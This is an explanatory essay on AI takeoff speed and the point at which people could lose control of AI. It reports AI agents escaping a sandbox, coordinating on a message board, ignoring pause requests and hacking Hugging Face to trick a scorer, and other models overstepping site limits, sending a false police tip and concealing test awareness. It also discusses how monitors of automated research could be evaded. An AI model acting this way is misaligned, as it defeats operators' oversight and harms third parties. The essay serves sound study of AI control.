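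The ceiling of nine follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. In his model, β cannot exceed 1, and everyone chooses from the same pool and learns equally little from a failed test. A real superintelligence might have ideas that no human would think of, or design one experiment that replaces fifty. Luuk also accepts that his limits are weaker where everything happens on computers, which is probably where an AI trying to escape human control would start.

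### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Karnofsky argued that people could lose to AI no cleverer than they are, if there were enough of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, he took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power advanced AI might need. He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for:

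10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

It could instead run 300 million copies for one year, which is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on each machine.

The number of AI copies that can work at the same time depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same hardware can run about 300 million copies. Training in three months takes hardware four times as powerful, which can run well over a billion.

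The result is very sensitive to the assumed size of the training run and the computation needed to run each copy. At 2021 prices, 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, so the table also considers a smaller training run or copies that need more computation. The first row uses Karnofsky's own figures.

| Calculations for training | Calculations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
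|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | About 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | About 30 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | About 3 million |
| 10^28 | 10^15 | About 300,000 |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a newer estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Based on the computing clusters projected for about 2027, he expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 300 million people, which is also Karnofsky's number, although the copies would still have to wait for experiments and for people.

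This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. A huge AI workforce could appear as soon as training ends, because the hardware to run it already exists. The window for controlling human-level AI might then be very short, even if AI stayed at that level for years. Continuous progress would make the change less abrupt. If a slightly worse AI comes first, as Christiano expects, people will already have been running huge numbers of copies and could use them to defend themselves. Karnofsky worries that the AIs people rely on for help might side with the AIs they are defending against.

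In this post, Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He doesn't try to show that AIs would attack. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group of AIs could dominate. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs are willing to work together against people, only their total number matters. That is true, but it assumes that the AIs would coordinate, which is what people who raise the objection doubt.

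An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about coordination. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

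OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they divided up the work, waited for one another's go-ahead and took on one another's goals. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. So hundreds of AI agents can organise without a human arranging it, at least when they all want help with the same kind of test. Overthrowing humanity is much more demanding, and a fair number of agents might refuse to cooperate.

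Karnofsky also assumes the AIs could get access to machines that people can't switch off. He suggests they might recruit human allies, or hide what they are really doing on a company's servers. He expects companies to make this much easier by putting AI in charge of businesses, robots and perhaps weapons. Limiting the number of copies might not help, because a single escaped AI could rent hardware and copy itself.

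Most AI hardware sits in a limited number of places, and Karnofsky accepts that people could shut it down if they saw what was happening. In his scenario, the AIs therefore have to behave well until they have a secure base. He expects some warning signs, but points out that populations can go from peace to revolution quickly once people see a chance of winning. If he is right, the danger point depends less on how clever each AI is than on what it can access and how closely people are watching.

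### A point of no return that nobody notices

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thinks people could lose their chance to prevent an AI takeover years before the takeover becomes visible. He calls this the point of no return and defines it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though the loss would probably be gradual.

Kokotajlo criticised Christiano's use of world output to measure takeoff. He argued that more capable AI would lead to both faster growth and the point of no return, but after separate delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and replace established competitors. To bring about the point of no return, an AI with harmful goals might only have to neutralise its opposition, which Kokotajlo described as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If its developers wrongly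 believe their safety method has worked, the AI only has to support the important people who already agree with them.

Control could also fail because of people. A company that dismisses the risk might use its AI to win the argument about it, or persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that society can no longer deal with the problem.

Kokotajlo pointed to the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. One reader replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example.

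On this view, an economically slow takeoff does not guarantee safety. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to talk a government out of proper safeguards. World output might then double over four years before it first doubles within one, so the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's definition even though people had already lost control.

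If a point of no return is invisible, nobody can check whether it has passed. It may also be less final than the name suggests, since officials who believed a false reassurance can change their minds after an accident. Kokotajlo answers that his claim is about uncertainty, and that anyone confident that rapid growth will come first has to explain why the two delays should match. That is a good reason not to wait for the economic statistics, but it doesn't show where the threshold is, and he agrees that the point of no return could come years after growth takes off.

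Stuart Russell describes a transition that could come earlier still. In the Noema article *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes him as saying that the transition happens when people have less time left before they lose control than they need to solve the control problem. Most of the people Russell talks to think this has already happened.

Suppose that solving the problem takes fifteen years and that AI will become uncontrollable in 2040. The transition then happens in 2025, whatever AI can do that year. If a faster takeoff moves the loss of control to 2035, the transition moves to 2020. The date of Russell's transition therefore depends heavily on takeoff speed and hardly on how capable current AI is.

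Unlike Kokotajlo's point of no return, this transition is reversible. A treaty that delayed advanced AI by ten years would reverse it, and so would AI systems that cut the safety research from fifteen years to three. Nobody knows either of the two times, and Russell relies on the views of people he knows, who may not be representative. He is pessimistic because companies are racing, and he says a company that stopped to solve the control problem would go out of business, so each works on its next model instead. Gardels writes that AI has crossed the later threshold too, but Russell, as Gardels quotes him, speaks of losing control as something that has not happened yet.

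### No particular level of capability

Jan Kulveit and colleagues coined "gradual disempowerment" for a failure that can happen without superintelligence or rebellion. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of those roles, that need weakens, and people could lose their influence even if every AI does what its owner asks.

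*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides disempowerment into steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, their real influence shrinks, and finally they lose any realistic way to regain it. People hand decisions to pilots and surgeons all the time without being disempowered, and Sienicki and Sienicki agree that delegation alone doesn't prove disempowerment. Delegation is harmless as long as people keep the right to decide, can replace the AI, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

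The danger is that people may keep the right to overrule an AI after they have lost the practical ability to do so. In a city whose electricity grid had run on AI for twenty years, the mayor could still order the AI off, but if the engineers who knew how to run the grid had retired, the order would black out the city. The city would have lost control without any improvement in the AI. A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice such dependence but also more time to become dependent, so it protects less against this danger than against a sudden takeover.

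Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also care more about how people use AI than about how intelligent it is, but they expect control to hold. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors may move fast, but businesses and public services take decades to reorganise around an invention and are especially cautious where mistakes could kill people. That gives people time to use ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. They argue that an AI needs power to do much harm, and that people can limit how much power it gets.

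The AI researcher Yann LeCun has a similar outlook. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects that people will develop countermeasures to each new danger and that new methods will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The two agree about what AI can do today and consider human extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who expects people to recover from failures can accept finding the control threshold by trial and error.

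The attack on Hugging Face counts against the idea that slow adoption protects people. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer had adopted it. Developers run their most capable models on their own networks first. From there, the agents reached another company within days, while the rest of the economy was still adapting to older systems.

A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that OpenAI ran these tests without its usual protections. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings come from the company at fault, which had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, they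 suggest that the incident was largely preventable, and that slow adoption matters less than whether developers use the safeguards they already have.

### A threshold that moves with safeguards

If the same model is a hundred times less likely to attack when it has ordinary protections around it, its capability alone can't determine whether people keep control. Carlsmith's countermeasures rest on the same idea. Sienicki and Sienicki express it as a "capability–control gap":

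G = C(AI) − C(control)

The gap is between AI capabilities that have serious consequences and the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop AI. It widens whenever these capabilities grow faster than the institutions' ability to control them.

Suppose AI capability and control could be measured on one scale, with AI at 50 points and control at 60, and that control fails when AI catches up. If AI gains 8 points a year and control gains 5, control fails after three years and four months. If AI improves ten times faster but control doesn't, it fails after about seven weeks. If both improve ten times faster, it fails after four months. Speeding up safeguards could therefore make up for part of a fast takeoff, but people would still have less time.

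Sienicki and Sienicki stress that no such scale exists. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove control is failing, because the safeguards may still have plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. This makes the idea easy to abuse, because someone can say after any outcome that control was or wasn't sufficient. It becomes useful when people measure one danger with and without a safeguard, as OpenAI did after the attack.

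Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still expect disaster. Safeguards might raise the threshold far into the human range and still be useless against a superintelligence. The gap also describes only what people could prevent in principle. They may not act in time, even if a safeguard would work.

OpenAI's record since the attack illustrates this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring its models across most uses, including every internal use that involves tools. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports on a lawsuit in which the state's attorney general alleges that on 20 September an agent got out of its isolated environment during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but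 the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In that time, an agent working at 10 to 100 times human speed could do 20 to 200 hours of human work. Faster detection would have saved only minutes, while an automatic stop would have saved almost two hours.

### How serious were the 2026 incidents?

California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether these cases count as loss of control depends on the definition. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, would apply the term when an AI departs from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended. By that standard, many small accidents are losses of control. Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control, which are more informative because they reflect an event's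 severity and persistence. The mildest degree, deviation, covers events that cause less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event.

The attack on Hugging Face was a deviation by this measure. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Once its staff understood what was happening, they could stop the agents.

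OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July.

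The harm was small mainly because of the agents' goal. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not improve their scores. But the agents had gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters and later to one of OpenAI's. Agents with the same access and a destructive goal might have caused what Stix and colleagues call a bounded loss of control, which people can contain only with difficulty. A scale based on harm can therefore make an incident look safer than it was.

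The consequences for OpenAI were larger than the damage the attack caused. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has identified the same challenge. No court has yet tested the allegations. The figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

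Anthropic's incidents were milder. In October it disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. One model submitted a government form, another ran commands on a university's server, and others obtained public data without paying for it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

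The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police found no sign that anyone had compromised their data. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Business Times reports in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. All of these cases are deviations too. But Anthropic discovered the false tip only on 28 September, more than two months after Claude sent it, so even an event that is easy to stop can go on for months if nobody is looking.

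None of these models was a superintelligence, and people eventually corrected all of them. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", a small failure that people can learn from before a catastrophic one. Kokotajlo considers such warnings one of the main things that make a takeoff slow in the sense that matters, regardless of how fast world output grows. Warnings are useful only if people have time to respond. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins (Stan, 2026).

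## How automated AI research could shorten the window

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual takeoff, sounded far more worried in September 2026, when he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This warning is consistent with his earlier view. In 2018 he expected a feedback loop that starts weakly and ends in runaway growth, so a gradual rise to human level could lead to a very fast rise beyond it.

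In this version of a fast takeoff, AI improves steadily until it can do AI research, and from then on each improvement also adds to the research effort. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, and that the first takes a year to develop, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. The first five generations take just over 23 months and the next five take about three weeks, even though no generation is a bigger improvement than the one before.

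I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described the same loop. The newer accounts add a long period before it, in which AI takes over research one task at a time inside ordinary companies.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modelled AI takeoff in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, companies spend more on computing power as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI within another year.

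In Davidson's model, takeoff lasts four years in total, but for the first three, AI still can't do every cognitive task that people can. If the human-level window opens when AI can do all of them and closes when AI is clearly superhuman, it lasts less than a year.

Davidson later concentrated on software, where progress doesn't depend on building new factories. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion*, which he co-wrote, distinguishes a feedback loop in software from slower ones in chip technology and chip production. In another 2025 paper, he and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, the software loop would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

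### When does the loop speed up?

Daniel Eth and Davidson set out the software loop most clearly in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They hold hardware fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work.

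Two forces oppose each other. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the one before. But if AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the research workforce. One software doubling requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the time each doubling takes, relative to the last, is:

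2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. With twice the workforce, the doubling takes 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and software grows exponentially.

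The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the first six doublings | Time for the next six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.7 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.5 months | 5 days |

Six doublings make software 64 times as efficient, and twelve make it about 4,000 times as efficient. Whether *r* is above or below 1 makes an enormous difference to how long the last six doublings take, but much less to the first six. Even if progress is slowing, the first six take less than ten months. If control fails before software becomes 64 times as efficient, people would have little time either way. The initial pace of progress may therefore matter more to the window than *r* does.

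Eth and Davidson start from today's pace of software progress, estimating that human researchers double the efficiency of AI software about every six months and that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. The chips used to train a leading model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

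The first automated researchers might also be very inefficient. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. That would delay the acceleration, although the cost of each copy's work would then start to fall.

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Epoch AI had done this for image recognition and estimated a central value of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to roughly 1 to 4 because such figures miss some improvements, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the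 historical progress had happened while computing power was growing.

That last range covers both a fizzle and an explosion. The two authors thought an explosion was at least decently likely, but the data don't establish that. The number of researchers is a crude measure of research, and nobody has observed a large AI workforce doing research on a fixed stock of chips.

### Chips and training runs

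AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a company replaces a thousand human researchers with a million automated ones but buys no more hardware, each has a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each human had. Past progress in software may also have depended on hardware growth, because bigger computers let researchers look for methods that work only at the new scale, and some of those were probably easy to find. With fixed hardware, researchers would run out of such methods.

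Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. These are good reasons to think progress would continue on fixed hardware, but weaker reasons to think it would keep accelerating, because nobody knows how many important methods work only in large models.

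Developers also spend months training their most powerful models. A loop that needs a new four-month run for every generation can complete only three a year, however clever the AI is. People would have time between generations to test each model.

But companies could shorten the runs. In one of the paper's examples, a training run initially takes two months, and then training becomes 30 times as efficient. A developer could then train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time, about three weeks. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last. Companies could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better instructions, tools or short additional training. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

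The time taken by training runs still matters for the window. If a developer keeps its runs at two months and uses every efficiency gain to train bigger models, it gives itself and everyone else six chances a year to pause and assess the results. It gives up those chances if it uses part of the gain to shorten the runs, even with no change in how well the software improves.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, imagines the loop month by month. A fictional American company uses each of its models to help build the next, and passes four stages in nine months:

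| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of the best engineers, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

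In the autumn, the company's staff find evidence that the AI doing most of their research is working against them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it takes the AI out of service and rebuilds from a model whose reasoning people can read. In both, people have to decide before the AI is superintelligent, and almost nobody outside the company and the government knows what is happening.

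The scenario's dates were never a firm prediction, and Kokotajlo's own best guess when it came out was about a year later. At the end of 2025, the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier by more than a year.

These revisions are mainly about when the loop starts. A later start gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the time between human-level AI and the loss of control. A later start might shorten that time if developers have far more chips by then.

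### How much AI research does AI do already?

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The group included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only a few thousand people work on research for the most advanced models, so adding the equivalent of millions more researchers would be a huge change.

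In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as one of several numbers the public could use to follow progress inside AI companies.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company used Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI, to level 5, with no human involvement. The 26% is work at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so AI at least did large parts of it under close direction. None of it had reached level 5. Anthropic classified the work from its own internal records, including Slack messages, and has a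 commercial interest in the result.

The figure is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That speedup is larger, probably because AI also helps with much of the other work. By the same arithmetic, if people still had to do the last 5% of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than 20 times as fast, and only full automation would remove that limit.

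For now, people mostly supply the judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one regular test, Claude has to make a small model's training code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

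Someone else sets the goal in that test. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A second AI, given the session's outcome, rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The increase suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the human had gone wrong.

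An outside test, PostTrainBench, also shows progress. It measures how well AI agents can improve another AI model after its main training. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the top score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026. This is a small version of the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, although the agents improved small models rather than designing their own successors.

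Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals, and that people remain better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Poor judgement could be a serious problem in a feedback loop, because an automated researcher that can't tell a good result from a mediocre one may pass mistakes on to its successors. The AI agents that did well at training a strong model with a weak supervisor had a similar limit. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

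Anthropic argues that this may hold progress back less than it seems, because great ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could move very fast with people supplying only an occasional idea. That is plausible for the next few generations of models, but less convincing for a hundredfold acceleration, when those ideas would have to arrive every few days.

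### Forecasts of full automation

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. One of his main pieces of evidence was the growth in time horizons. He cited METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought it was not unreasonable to expect AI to complete 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, so progress has probably been somewhat slower than that, though unreleased models may do better.

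OpenAI has set itself dates as well. Pachocki expected AI "research interns" by September 2026, and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes him on the next goal, a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, which roughly fits the first target. Stan reports that the September paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

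Pachocki and Clark know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but they also work for companies that benefit if people believe them. Still, their statements are more than advertising. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI companies to slow development voluntarily for safety reasons. The September paper also acknowledges that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. It lists limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles, according to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026).

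### Why control might fail at the start of the loop

If automated AI research could take AI from human level to superintelligence in months, the last time to act without rushing is before that research begins. Some people therefore place the control threshold at that point, and several company policies and international statements draw a line at or near it.

The time left is only part of their argument. To get the full speed-up, a company has to take people out of the work. One participant in Field and colleagues' interviews predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people by every means. The people who slow research down are also the ones who would notice if something went wrong. At ordinary speed, a company can have a person approve every important experiment. But if research goes a hundred times as fast, an approval that takes a day holds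 up work that would have taken a hundred days at ordinary speed.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much people would have to supervise. Simon Lermen supposes that a company runs 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word. Together the agents produce:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

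A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 600 million words a week, or a little under 100 million a day. That is about one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, the share they could read falls to roughly one millionth after four years.

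Lermen's guess of 10,000 agents was conservative. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. However, they may not each have produced 1,000 tokens a second.

The head of a large laboratory mostly looks at results, and people overseeing agents don't need to read every word either. Random checks work well against common problems. If agents misbehave in one session out of every thousand, reading 5,000 random sessions gives a better than 99% chance of finding a case. But if one session in ten million contains a deliberate attempt to corrupt the next model, reading the same number gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one, and a single successful attempt might do lasting damage.

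Companies therefore use AI to choose which transcripts people read. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action by its agents before it happens. In August, the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore see roughly one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so the human review depends on whether the monitors pick the right ones.

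The monitors might miss a model that hides what it is thinking. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which measurements inside the model suggested that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though it said so in only about 1%. An automated researcher might also switch to methods of reasoning that people can't read, because they are more efficient. And people tend to stop checking a system that has been right many times.

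Lermen adds that automation probably helps capability research more than alignment research, because it is easy to score whether a program is faster or a proof is correct, but not whether a model is honest. Companies could offset this by giving safety work more resources. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, compared with about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out.

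Lermen expects that developers could eventually lose the ability to go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. But if a company's automated researchers stop when told to, and people can still correct them, the start of the automated research loop is only a deadline, and control fails some time after it.

The control threshold could also be the point at which automated AI research starts. Automated researchers write the monitoring software, prepare the training data and run the tests for their successors. If their goals gave them reason to block human correction, they would be well placed to do so, even if they were no more intelligent than the people they had replaced. Freezing their abilities for five years might not help if they had already weakened the tools people would use to examine them. The danger at the start therefore depends on the AI's goals and on how much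 of this work people can still check independently. It doesn't depend on takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff makes mistakes much harder to undo.

Outsiders may also not know when the loop begins. Seventeen of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. They thought companies would want to deny competitors the advantage and save scarce chips for their own research. The sample is small and self-selected, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI already use models internally before releasing them.

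More openness may not fully solve this. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether automated research will make AI progress accelerate or level off. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data can fit both views. Someone who expects an explosion in AI progress sees the rise from 1% to 26% as the beginning of one, while a sceptic sees a company automating its easiest work first. If nobody can tell in advance which view is right, anyone who wants to stop before an explosion has to choose a stopping point without knowing how close it is.

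## Where companies and governments have drawn the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for what they will do when their models become dangerously capable. All three treat the automation of AI research as a danger point and deal separately with models that might evade human control. These thresholds mark where a company has to act, and none claims that control fails exactly there. Whether acting at that point is early enough depends on how fast AI is improving.

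### Automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", plausibly caused by automation, in which AI capabilities improve at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.

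Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers ordinarily triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". For example, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could lie on either side of the line. METR also used a different baseline and looked only at well-defined tasks. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already reported that ruling out having reached an earlier version of the threshold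 was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

For this level, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and publish its findings for outside review. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It adds that AI may by then have done much of the analysis behind that argument and could have manipulated the evidence.

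Anthropic does not promise to meet its own recommendation if others ignore it. It commits to delaying development where necessary only when it clearly leads its competitors, or when every competitor at this level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, it may pause but doesn't have to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter on this point. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then tighten security. At the "Critical" level, where a model can fully automate research, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

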